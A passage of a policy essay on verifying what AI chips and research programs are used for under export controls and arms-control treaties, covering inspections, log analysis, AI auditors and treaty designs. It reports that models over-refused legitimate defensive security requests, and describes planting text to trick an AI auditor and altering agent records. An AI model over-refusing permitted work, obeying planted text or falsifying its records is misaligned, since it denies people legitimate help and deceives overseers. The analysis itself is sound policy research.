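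Another, more original condition requires an application to include an assurance that nobody will pass model weights trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without permission. This at least allows for the possibility that the model matters more than the chips, but copied weights are much harder to trace than a resold computer.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) considers it structurally very difficult to verify intended use inside China. Buyers can redirect chips after import, shell companies can hide the real user, and China's policy of military-civil fusion deliberately blurs the line between commercial and military work. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calls it nearly impossible to verify users or uses once the chips arrive. There appears to be no public count of post-delivery checks in China comparable to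 the figures for 1998.

Even the buyers' identities are in doubt. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, two approved buyers of Nvidia chips had empty offices and unknown addresses. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee said that Nvidia had sold at least 879,000 advanced chips, with the Commerce Department's approval, to companies linked to the Chinese military (Appel, 2026, *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*). These links are a good reason for suspicion, but they don't establish what the companies do with their computers, just as army ties didn't for the telecommunications buyers in 1998.

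It would take about 110,000 eight-chip servers to hold 879,000 chips, far too many for inspectors to visit one by one. But the same chips would occupy only 88 sites if they were kept in clusters of 10,000, and Commerce checked more computers than that in 1998. Inspectors could therefore still confirm where most of the chips were if the buyers kept them in large clusters and China allowed the visits.

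A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country. On 16 November Commerce announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Inquisitr reported that the rule would take effect in 90 days, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gave the date as 19 November.

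Nvidia is also adding restrictions on foreign sales and increasing its tracking of chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026). Schilling, in *KI-Chip-Exporte*, writes that the company wants closer control over where customers install its chips and who uses them through the cloud. Tracking could alert Nvidia when a chip leaves its declared site, without the six-month limit that China placed on visits in 1998. Nvidia will still have to ask customers what they use the chips for, even when the chips stay at their declared sites.

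## What code, data, research records and people can add

Commerce's agents saw little more than a supercomputer's surroundings and had to ask the owner what it was for. An inspector of an AI program could ask for much more, including the training data and code, the finished model, the accounts, staff interviews and the instructions people write for AI agents. These sources differ in how much they reveal about the program's subject matter, its function and the intention behind it.

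### Data, code and the finished model

As in the virus example, training data and the scoring rule are good evidence of a program's subject matter and function. An inspector could re-run part of the training to check that the declared data and code produce the declared model. This would expose a false declaration about that model, but not about another model the operator trains elsewhere.

States may also refuse to open their code. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) studied how to check that an AI system cannot fire a military drone's weapons without a human decision. Mittelsteadt thought it politically unlikely that a state would show inspectors all of a drone's software, and doubted that even talented engineers could decipher algorithms produced by machine learning. Mittelsteadt therefore proposed a compromise in which the state opens only a "verification zone", such as the software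 that releases the weapon. If an order to fire can come from a closed part, the inspector assumes that an AI system could have sent it.

A research program could similarly open its scoring rules and simulators while keeping its training methods secret, but an operator could keep an incriminating simulator in the closed part. Every order to fire a drone's weapon has to pass through the weapon's own controls, whereas research has no single point that all the work must pass through.

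Tests of the finished model show what it can do. *CyberDualEval* (2026) uses 430 tasks drawn from software with known flaws, each divided into three phases. The model explains the flaw, then demonstrates it (for example, by crashing the program), and finally builds a working exploit. A model that succeeded at the third phase could help to build attack tools, but it could also do what the PHP auditors did. Inspectors also need to confirm that they are testing the model the operator uses, and the science of such tests is still at an early stage, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

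### Money, customers and test ranges

Baker and colleagues suggest auditing an organisation's payments and checking whether its claimed activities are plausible for that kind of organisation. For instance, a large AI company that said it had used $1 billion worth of compute for weather simulations would deserve suspicion. An organisation could forge the documents, but that is riskier when staff can report it.

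A program's budget can be evidence of its purpose. If the money comes from a military command whose job is to attack foreign networks, the purpose is probably not civilian. But many defence ministries fund both protection and attack, and a ministry can hide its role by working through a company. A customer list or a connection to a classified network can show that the user is military, but not what the user does with the system. Even Claude's developer apparently could not see how the model was used in the Venezuelan raid.

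Links to physical weapons are easier to interpret. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, reports that under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. A model that steers missiles must eventually be installed in one, and engineers will want to try it on a test range, where satellites may see it, though by then the research may have been over for years. By contrast, developers of a tool for attacking networks can test it indoors on a simulated network and send it out of the laboratory electronically.

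### People who know the plans

Staff can reveal intentions that nobody has written down. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They propose letting employees read some of their employer's declarations in confidence and report any that are false. Regular in-person meetings with inspectors would make it harder for a government to silence employees. Interviews could also catch people who don't want to reveal anything but give inconsistent answers.

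Suppose each person who knows about a hidden purpose has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people does so is

1 − 0.99^n

or 94 per cent for 287 people and about 10 per cent for ten. The number that matters is how many people know the purpose, which may be far smaller than the number who work on the model. An engineer can honestly tell an inspector that a tool finds software flaws without knowing what the sponsors want the flaws for.

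Automation will probably reduce the number of witnesses. Baker and colleagues expect that some people will remain, such as leaders, overseers and those who build and maintain data centres. Leaders are the most likely of these to know the plans, but they are probably also the least likely to disclose them. Baker and colleagues also mention training AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that training, but the people who removed it would also be possible witnesses.

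Spies can look for the same information without the inspected party's consent. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work.

### Instructions written for AI researchers

Human researchers can keep much of a project's purpose in their heads. A scientist who has worked at a weapons laboratory for ten years doesn't need a memo explaining why the director wants a certain result. An AI agent usually starts a task with only its general training and the material someone gives it, so a person has to describe the goal, the constraints and what counts as success. Agents then write instructions for one another and often write out their reasoning as they work. Automated research may therefore leave a much fuller written record of its aims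 than human research does.

The requirements in these instructions can reveal a tool's function even if nobody states it. Engineers repairing a power-station controller need to find the flaw and test a patch. If they plan to use the flaw in a war, they may need access that survives software updates, stays hidden for months and works on the exact equipment a neighbouring country has installed. A sponsor who leaves these requirements out risks getting a less useful weapon. Defenders sometimes ask for stealth too, when they hire a team to imitate a determined attacker, but such requirements are probably much stronger evidence of a tool's purpose than any pattern of chip use.

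*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) grades requests by criteria that include how much of an attack the model would carry out and how often legitimate users make such requests. Scanning one's own code for flaws contributes little to an attack. Writing exploits for those flaws contributes more, and searching the internet for vulnerable machines and running the exploits against them completes most of it. Few legitimate users would need that last step, so an inspector who found records of it would have good evidence of function and some evidence of intention.

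### What AI systems can learn from conversation logs

A large program's records would be far too long for people to read, but AI companies already use models to sort logs of this size. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that uses a model to summarise each conversation, groups similar ones and shows analysts only descriptions of the groups. It recovered the correct topic categories with 94 per cent accuracy in a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, against 5 per cent for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense would not be much of an obstacle.

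Other studies come closer to classifying purpose. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) sorted conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan into work, coursework and personal use. The classifier agreed with human labels on 88 per cent of 194 conversations. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

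kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa was 0.82, which implies that chance alone would produce agreement on about a third of the conversations. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports 83.9 per cent agreement across 1,600 sessions on what users wanted. Most errors involved opening messages that were short or ambiguous, or that had several aims.

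Topics seem to be easier to identify than aims. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which GPT-4 agreed with human judges fairly well on a conversation's subject (a kappa of 0.70) and less well on the user's intent (0.57). The intent categories included summarising a text and looking up information, which, in the terms used for AI programs, are closer to function than to intention. None of these studies tested whether a classifier could tell an attacker from a defender, and most of the users had little reason to disguise what they were doing.

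Security work is a harder case because attackers and defenders use the same vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students had made to AI models while defending live computer systems in a competition. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2 per cent of them. They refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 per cent of the rest. Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests that included such a statement and 11.6 per cent of those that didn't.

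Newer models may judge such requests better, and a model can refuse without concluding that the user is an attacker. There is still good reason to give a claim of authorisation little weight, because an attacker can make it too. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused one request but carried out another that asked for the same actions after a different introduction. They concluded that a user's true intent cannot in general be reliably deduced from the request alone.

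False alarms would be a problem here too. If ten of 100,000 records reveal a plan to attack, an AI reader that classifies 88 per cent of both hostile and harmless records correctly would flag about nine of the ten, along with some 12,000 harmless records. The inspector would need a way to investigate the alarms, preferably by reading all of a project's records together. Clio revealed a pattern across conversations that helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam. The same approach might expose an attacker who splits a job into many innocent-looking requests, a tactic Linder and colleagues warn about.

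### An AI inspector that gives short answers

No government is likely to let a rival read all its research records. But an AI inspector could read them inside a sealed computer and release only a verdict. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a prototype in which the owner of some private files lets an AI auditor search them. An outside party sends the auditor questions and receives only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". One of four answers carries at most two bits of information, so with 40 questions the outsider learns at most

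40 × log₂(4) = 80 bits

which is about as much as ten typed characters.

Rowstron tried the prototype on the code of 21 published computer science papers. The auditor had to check, among other things, whether the code implemented what the paper described. When Rowstron supplied the wrong papers, the answer was no in every case. Answers to vaguer questions, such as whether the code was good enough for everyday use, were less stable, and 18 of them changed even though the code had not. The question of whether a program is preparing an attack is probably closer to the vaguer kind.

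The prototype would need considerable work before two rival states could use it. It only simulated the sealed computer, and it sent parts of the files to an outside company's model. The owner could also plant text in the files that tricks the auditor into approving them. The system keeps a signed log of everything the auditor reads, so an investigation might uncover the trick later, but the outsider would already have received a false verdict.

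Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a verification system for states that do not trust each other's chips. At least three computers would check the same randomly chosen records, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and no result would leave the building unless all of them agreed. Cankaya expects that total FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to catch covert AI work, and considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. The operator would keep old records so that inspectors could examine them again when better software became available. It is not yet known how accurately AI inspectors would judge such records or how well they would resist deception.

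### Altered, staged and missing records

The program that runs an AI agent usually also writes the record of what the agent did. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 such programs and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program. The best AI reader of the records correctly named the software fault an agent had been working on in 91 per cent of runs, but it noticed only 49 per cent of the researchers' careful alterations. A panel of people noticed 37 per cent.

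A digital seal shows only that nobody has changed a record since the program wrote it, so it can't expose a record that was false from the start. When Dai and colleagues made one program write false records, its seals were valid on all 28. They also kept a second log, outside the program, of what passed between it and the model. By comparing the two, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. They also found that one widely used program had left out some of the model's actions in 19 of 28 runs without any tampering, so an inspector shouldn't treat every mismatch as a sign of cheating.

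An independent log can establish that people gave an agent an instruction, but not that they meant it. A sponsor could have thousands of agents do real work on hospital security to show inspectors, and run the attack program elsewhere. The sponsor could also word each task neutrally or discuss the plans only in person. Future models may also do more of their reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read, which is why Cankaya includes readable reasoning among the requirements that states might agree on.

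An explicit order to prepare an attack would still be powerful evidence. Suppose inspectors would find one in the records of 40 per cent of offensive programs and 0.5 per cent of defensive ones, where it might come from a training exercise. Finding one would have a likelihood ratio of 80 and would raise the estimated probability that a program is offensive from 20 to 95 per cent. Finding nothing would lower it only to 13 per cent. If sponsors became more careful and inspectors could find such an order in only 4 per cent of offensive programs, finding one would raise the 20 per cent estimate to 67 per cent, and finding nothing would lower it only to about 19 per cent.

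### Iran and the level of enrichment

Nuclear inspectors can measure a physical property that can indicate purpose. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment increases that share. Most power stations need less than 5 per cent, while weapons typically use about 90. Some research and naval reactors also use highly enriched uranium, but they are few and fairly well known. A country that enriches uranium far beyond 5 per cent can therefore be expected to explain why. Iran has enriched uranium to 60 per cent, which alarmed other governments, although it has always denied wanting a weapon.

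The amount of work a uranium enrichment plant has done would be a much poorer indicator of its purpose than the uranium it produces. By the time uranium is enriched to 4 per cent, the plant has done about three-quarters of the work needed to make it weapons-grade. The last quarter is a relatively small step, like specialising a general AI model, but an inspector can detect it by analysing a sample of the uranium.

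Even in Iran's case, conclusions about past weapons work came from evidence other than uranium accounts. According to the IAEA (2018), Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program* reproduces the agency's finding that this work did not go beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. The IAEA also had no credible indications that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with a possible military program, and some of the work was computer modelling of a nuclear explosive, which needs no uranium. Even complete uranium accounts could therefore have failed to reveal the effort.

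The inspectors relied on documents and people instead. For the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues Regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), Iran supplied written explanations and related documents, experts from both sides met, and inspectors visited sites, including one at Parchin. A 2011 IAEA report also drew on intelligence from member states, purchase records and an interview with a member of the smuggling network that had supplied Iran.

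All of these methods, including the analysis of samples, need access. In November 2026 the IAEA said it was increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared the year before but had not let the agency inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). IAEA inspectors also had not returned to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Nuclear sites were hit again in the war that began in February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

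### Whether compute has an enrichment level

A compute equivalent of enrichment would be a reading that weapons programs need to reach and civilian programs hardly ever do. None of the obvious candidates qualifies:

| Compute reading | Peaceful work that can produce the same reading |
|---|---|
| Very high total FLOP | Training a leading commercial model |
| Mostly internal inference | Research agents improving a future product |
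| Thousands of small training runs | A search for cheaper training methods |
| No outside customers | Basic research, or a product before its launch |

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that methods from nuclear inspections, such as cameras, declarations and searches for undeclared items, could produce reliable accounts of AI chips. That is plausible, but such accounts would be like knowing how much uranium a country has and where it is, but not how far the country has enriched it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can check physical measurements against objective standards, while AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues similarly expect that AI inspectors will have to judge whether a capability is dangerous,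 whereas chemical inspectors can check whether a substance is present.

The closest equivalents to a sample of highly enriched uranium are in a program's data and records. Examples would be records of unauthorised practice on an exact copy of a neighbouring country's power grid, or an order to run exploits against strangers' machines. But such signs exist mainly for programs with a specific target, and the inspector would have to read secret material to find them.

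### Access that reassures one side and exposes the other

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Vaynman and fellow political scientist Andrew Coe argue that rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, even though both could save money by doing so, because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors need enough access to show that a state is complying, but what they learn may also help an enemy attack it. If one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely give, the two will not reach an agreement, even if neither intends to cheat.

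Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of their main cases. UN inspectors searched the country for banned weapons, and in 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services. A government that expects this has reason to obstruct inspectors even if it has no banned weapons left.

The trade-off is especially severe for research on network defence. If one record in 1,000 would reveal a program's true purpose, the 3,200 random checks from the earlier network-tap example would very probably find one, but at 5,000 words a record the inspector would have to read 16 million words. If the program is defensive, many of those words will describe unrepaired flaws in the country's own networks, which an attacker would want to know about. An honest defender therefore has a strong reason to refuse the inspection, so refusal would be poor evidence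 of guilt.

Arms inspectors have sometimes used measurements narrow enough for both sides to accept. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25 but carried three warheads instead of one. Inspectors could tell the two missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, without seeing how the warheads worked. Hickey notes that inspections under the treaty gave each side adequate information while limiting the risk to its other secrets. Cankaya describes a later system, CIVET, which uses simple hardware that both sides can examine to analyse radiation readings from warheads, and shows inspectors only whether the object passes.

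An AI inspector could apply the same idea to text, but an answer could still do harm even if it were limited to 80 bits. A single "true" could reveal that a country knows about a flaw in its rival's missile-warning system, or has failed to notice one in its own. The two sides would have to agree on specific questions in advance. They might let the inspector ask whether any agent had received an order to run an exploit against a machine in the rival's territory. A truthful "false" would somewhat reassure the rival about attacks in progress, but the sponsors could still be planning to give that order later.

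## Agreements that do not depend on knowing purpose

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons. To check compliance, each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions, but it didn't have to know which weapon each test was for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the treaty as a precedent for limits on AI, because a numerical limit leaves less room for dispute than a rule that the parties can interpret differently. States that cannot determine the purpose of a rival's research could still make at least four kinds of agreement.

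| Design | What inspectors would measure | What a rival would learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Size and timing of large training runs | Whether a much stronger model may be coming | Exposes how quickly a state can build models |
| Cap on training compute | Size of every substantial run, and the location of chips | Whether anyone is training a stronger general model | Stops harmless research too |
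| Lists of permitted models and uses | Which model each chip ran, and on what text | Whether only approved models are running, for allowed work | Needs deep access to secret material |
| Limits on weapons | Number, type and abilities of deployed weapons | What the other side's forces can do now | Leaves research free, and exposes weapon designs |

### Advance notice of large training runs

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set number of FLOP and let monitors follow it, but both could train models of any size. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare some of these records with chip inventories and request access to a site if the evidence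 suggested a violation.

The coding company, the network defenders and the attackers have identical ledgers, so they would all file the same declaration. A rival would not know which of them it faced, but it could prepare for a stronger general model. Daley thinks this warning is worth having if both sides expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to last, and the drawbacks of an emergency effort to catch up outweigh the benefits of secrecy. If a lead could become permanent, the leading side would have little reason to warn the other.

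A warning has to arrive before the model is finished. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take the 10,000-chip example cluster about 29 days, but a cluster ten times as large could finish it in about three. If the secretariat needed a week to notice an undeclared run, it could still interrupt the run on the smaller cluster, but the operator of the larger one would already have had time to copy the model elsewhere.

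The records could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Even complete records would miss some improvements. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new abilities by using more computation when they answer, without a new training run. Specialising a model would also probably take far less computation than any threshold.

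### A cap on training compute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. Its draft treaty, proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues for a coalition led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. For permitted runs above 10^22 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to give written approval. These limits are low, since MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025.

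Under the draft, unauthorised development that breaks the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so a state could not excuse a secret run by calling it medical research, and inspectors would not have to disprove that claim. But the draft also allows targeted military attacks on such projects as a last resort, so a mistaken accusation could be very dangerous.

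The limits would affect the earlier examples quite differently:

| Computation | FLOP | Under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Specialising step with a billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^20 | Free of any oversight |
| Training the sonar model 1,000 times | 6 × 10^21 | Free of any oversight |
| Specialising step, 10,000 times larger | 4.2 × 10^24 | Banned |
| Training the general model | 6 × 10^24 | Banned |

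The cap would stop both the attackers and the coding company from training their general models. The navy could keep developing its sonar model, and anyone who already had a good general model could adapt it for attack with a little more training. A cap therefore reassures a rival about new general models much more than about the use of existing ones.

The draft acknowledges that inspectors can check for the creation of a new model much more easily than for dangerous uses of an old one. In 2025 it treated this as tolerable because existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the development of superintelligence. It also said that an agreement would have to control inference once models could automate a substantial part of AI research. OpenAI's heavy use of research agents in 2026 suggests that negotiators could no longer leave inference out, even though Google found no significant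 acceleration of research as a whole.

The paper also concedes that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets. Because better methods keep reducing the compute a given ability needs, the agreement would also restrict research on those methods. The draft exempts research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, if it does not advance general abilities. Inspectors would therefore have to judge a project's purpose in the sense of its function, though not its sponsors' plans.

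A cap could also become harder to sustain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause leading AI development while the supply of compute keeps growing. With more compute, a country that cheats can reach the paused frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. The agreement remains workable only while the monitoring it requires costs neither country more than it gains from cooperating. In Gan's simulations, verified safety research on both sides extends that period to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8.

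The politics are at least as difficult. Cankaya and colleagues quote US Vice President JD Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said that he did not know, because China might not pause too.

### Lists of permitted models and uses

An agreement could instead specify what may run on the chips. Cankaya suggests that states might have to get each AI system approved before deploying it, even internally, perhaps by having it pass a standard set of tests. They might also ban uses such as fraud, covert influence campaigns, and helping unauthorised people with chemical or biological work.

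Enforcing a list of approved models requires no judgement about purpose, because an inspector could check whether the hash of the model on a chip matches the hash of an approved model. Enforcing a list of banned uses does require such judgement, because whether a request is allowed can depend on who makes it, as with the CDC's requests to Claude.

To check either list, Cankaya would capture evidence that identifies every single pass of data through a model, including the text that went in and came out. Inspectors would examine only a random sample, because a state that wants to keep its cheating secret has to escape detection every time. Such a state will probably be deterred if

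probability of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If a forbidden operation were worth $10 billion to a government and exposure would cost it $50 billion, a detection probability above 20 per cent would be enough to deter it. But software faults can look like cheating. With five million checks a day, a false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce five false accusations a day. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree beforehand on a procedure for deciding whether each alarm was caused by error or malice.

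Cankaya also expects governments and companies to accept the equipment only if it costs less than a tenth as much as the monitored hardware, and preferably less than a hundredth.

### Limits on weapons and their use

States could restrict the weapons that result from research rather than the research itself. A drone or missile is easier to count than a model, but its software is hard to check, and an army could replace that software hours after an inspector approved it.

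Harack, Trager and colleagues discuss ways around this problem in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative. A state could show that a drone's chip, memory or power supply is too weak for it to operate without human control, so that new software alone would probably not make it autonomous. Or the drone could keep a sealed log of what it did, which a neutral body would examine after the conflict. The first method could help an enemy design countermeasures, since almost any detail of a weapon can be useful for doing so. The second would reassure a rival only long after the drone had acted. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious work.

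Cyberweapons are harder still. Harack and colleagues consider robust agreements about their creation infeasible, because states can develop and store them in secret. An agreement could prohibit particular attacks instead. As a first step towards its cap, MIRI proposes that the United States and China jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The victim of such an attack would usually notice the damage without inspecting anyone's research, but might never find out who was responsible.

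### Where compute totals are enough

Cankaya objects that total FLOP and the split between training and inference reveal little about compliance with detailed rules. This objection applies most strongly to lists of approved and forbidden models or uses. If two clusters have identical totals, one could be running an approved model and the other a forbidden one, or both could be running the same approved model, one for a hospital and the other for a fraudster.

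An advance notice rule is affected least, because it applies to total compute. A 2 per cent measurement error on the example cluster is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, well below a reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors would still have to search for secret clusters.

The cap falls in between. The same error could conceal 60 runs at MIRI's lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, but not even one at the 10^24 limit. On a cluster ten times as large, it could conceal six runs at the limit. MIRI's draft would also restrict which training techniques larger runs may use, and a compute total cannot show which techniques were used. The draft therefore supplements accounting with resident inspectors, cameras, reviews of code and data, and re-running declared work.

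The objection doesn't apply to limits on weapons, since they don't depend on how much computation produced a weapon. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods for enforcing AI agreements, describes a more modest role for compute limits that seems right for the other designs. A threshold marks the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible, and inspectors have to verify how the owner uses any larger amount.

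### Exemptions for military work

Governments will probably want to exempt their armed forces from any such agreement. But somebody would then have to define military work and check that exempt projects fit the definition, which again requires knowing their purpose.

The European Union's AI Act has such an exemption. Article 2, as amended in 2026, excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of who sells or uses them. Suppose a company develops software that finds vehicles in satellite images. The Act does not cover the software if the company supplies it only to an army, but does if the company also sells it to the police for their own work. According to Recital 24, which explains the exclusion, an army that buys the civilian version can still use it outside the Act, while a military system later used for humanitarian work comes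 within the Act, even though the code and computation could be the same in all these cases.

The Act justifies the exclusion on the grounds that national security is the responsibility of each member state and that international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. But Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) describes how hard it is to find the boundary. The EU's highest court distinguishes threats to national security from threats to public security partly by how serious and immediate they are, which a developer can't know when it puts a system on the market. Member states have no common definition of national security, and critics fear that governments will stretch the exemption to cover work such as border control.

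The EU has courts that can settle such disputes and authorities that can investigate a company, but two rival states have neither between them. Suppose a treaty adopted MIRI's cap but exempted military work, and the operator of the example cluster said that a tenth of its compute was military. In 90 days that tenth would amount to 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the cap. If inspectors accepted the label, the operator could use that compute to train a forbidden model, but checking the label would expose the secrets that the exemption was supposed to protect.

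A rule that covered only military work would have the same problem in reverse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* proposes monitoring and limiting the compute that countries use to develop military AI, but not other AI. It hypothesizes that compute correlates more closely with specific risks in military applications than in AI generally. That may be true of large command systems, but the sonar model needs hardly any compute. A state could also avoid the limit by calling its program civilian, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat.

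Nuclear negotiators found exemptions that were easier to check. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from a distance. Giving a different reason for an explosion in the atmosphere could not make it count as an underground one. A 1974 treaty set a 150-kiloton limit that applied only to weapons tests, so the two sides needed a second treaty in 1976 to apply the same limit to individual explosions for peaceful uses such as excavation.

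An exemption for AI could similarly depend on quantity. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, whoever owns them. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP. But armed forces may want far more chips, and with 1,600 H100s they could reach the cap in about a week.

### Rules without exemptions

A rule that applied to everyone would avoid arguments over how to label a program. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a proposed treaty that would require developers above a compute threshold to submit to audits. Ideally, it would cover public and private developers, both civilian and military. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause a developer's work if the risks were unacceptable.

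MIRI's cap would also block harmless research, such as vaccine work that needed a new general model of the size in the table. The draft therefore lets its technical body authorise exceptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. These exceptions also depend on purpose, but unlike the EU's military exclusion, they come with oversight. Researchers would have to show their work to obtain permission, so a state trying to hide a weapons program would gain little by applying.

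Armed forces may refuse monitoring on any terms. MIRI's draft acknowledges that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, including those that do no AI work. It proposes using more automated checks and giving foreigners less physical access at these sites, while still requiring proof that they are not training forbidden models. It admits that unequal checks could look unfair. Harack and colleagues also expect near-term verification methods to work better for civilian AI than for organisations as secretive as the military.

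### Fear of spying and demands for access

All of these designs require some access. More access reassures a rival but exposes more secrets, which limits how much a state will allow. Daley argues that this problem can reinforce itself. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, so its rival cannot be sure it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

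A government under inspection may offer less access as its rival gets better at analysing records. An AI system that spots a forbidden training run in a set of records may also work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's data centres are. The inspected government also has to consider what future systems could learn from records its rival has kept.

Engineers also cannot decide how much doubt is acceptable. In the debates over a nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity, but nobody knew how practical this was. Opponents assumed conditions that favoured a cheat, while supporters stressed how difficult the work would be and what would happen to a country that was caught. Daley expects similar arguments over how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find.

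The Oxford and RAND reports are more hopeful. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread training over many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that treaties will have to cover even secret military uses. They still conclude that states, which cannot verify rules on computation in data centres today, could do so within a few years. A crash program might take about a year to cover a few important sites, and a sturdier system with wider coverage would probably take one to three years of intense work.

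The plan is to check the inspected party's data against recorded hashes in a data centre that both sides inspect and guard, preferably in a neutral country. Either side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if the other tried to seize the computers. The plan might also need human assessors for cases that software could not settle. Because assessors would remember what they saw, the report discusses making them live and work in isolation for years, though it describes this as unworkable in most cases.

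Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for RAND. They outline a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, and they think whistleblower programs and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation. But they expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until research on them makes substantial progress.

These findings don't refute Daley, because they mainly concern what engineers could build if governments wanted it. Daley asks whether governments would still want it as the demands for access grew. The answer is uncertain, since Daley's argument rests on nuclear history and no two states have yet tried to inspect each other's AI clusters. That history also contains a counterexample. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways to verify missiles late in the Cold War widened the range of possible agreements and helped make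 the INF Treaty possible.

Some of the designs would set off the cycle more than others. Harack and colleagues note that simple restrictions on how operators connect their chips reveal very little about what the chips are doing, but slow permitted work and cannot completely prevent large training runs. Lists of permitted uses would probably cause the most trouble, because inspectors need the text itself.

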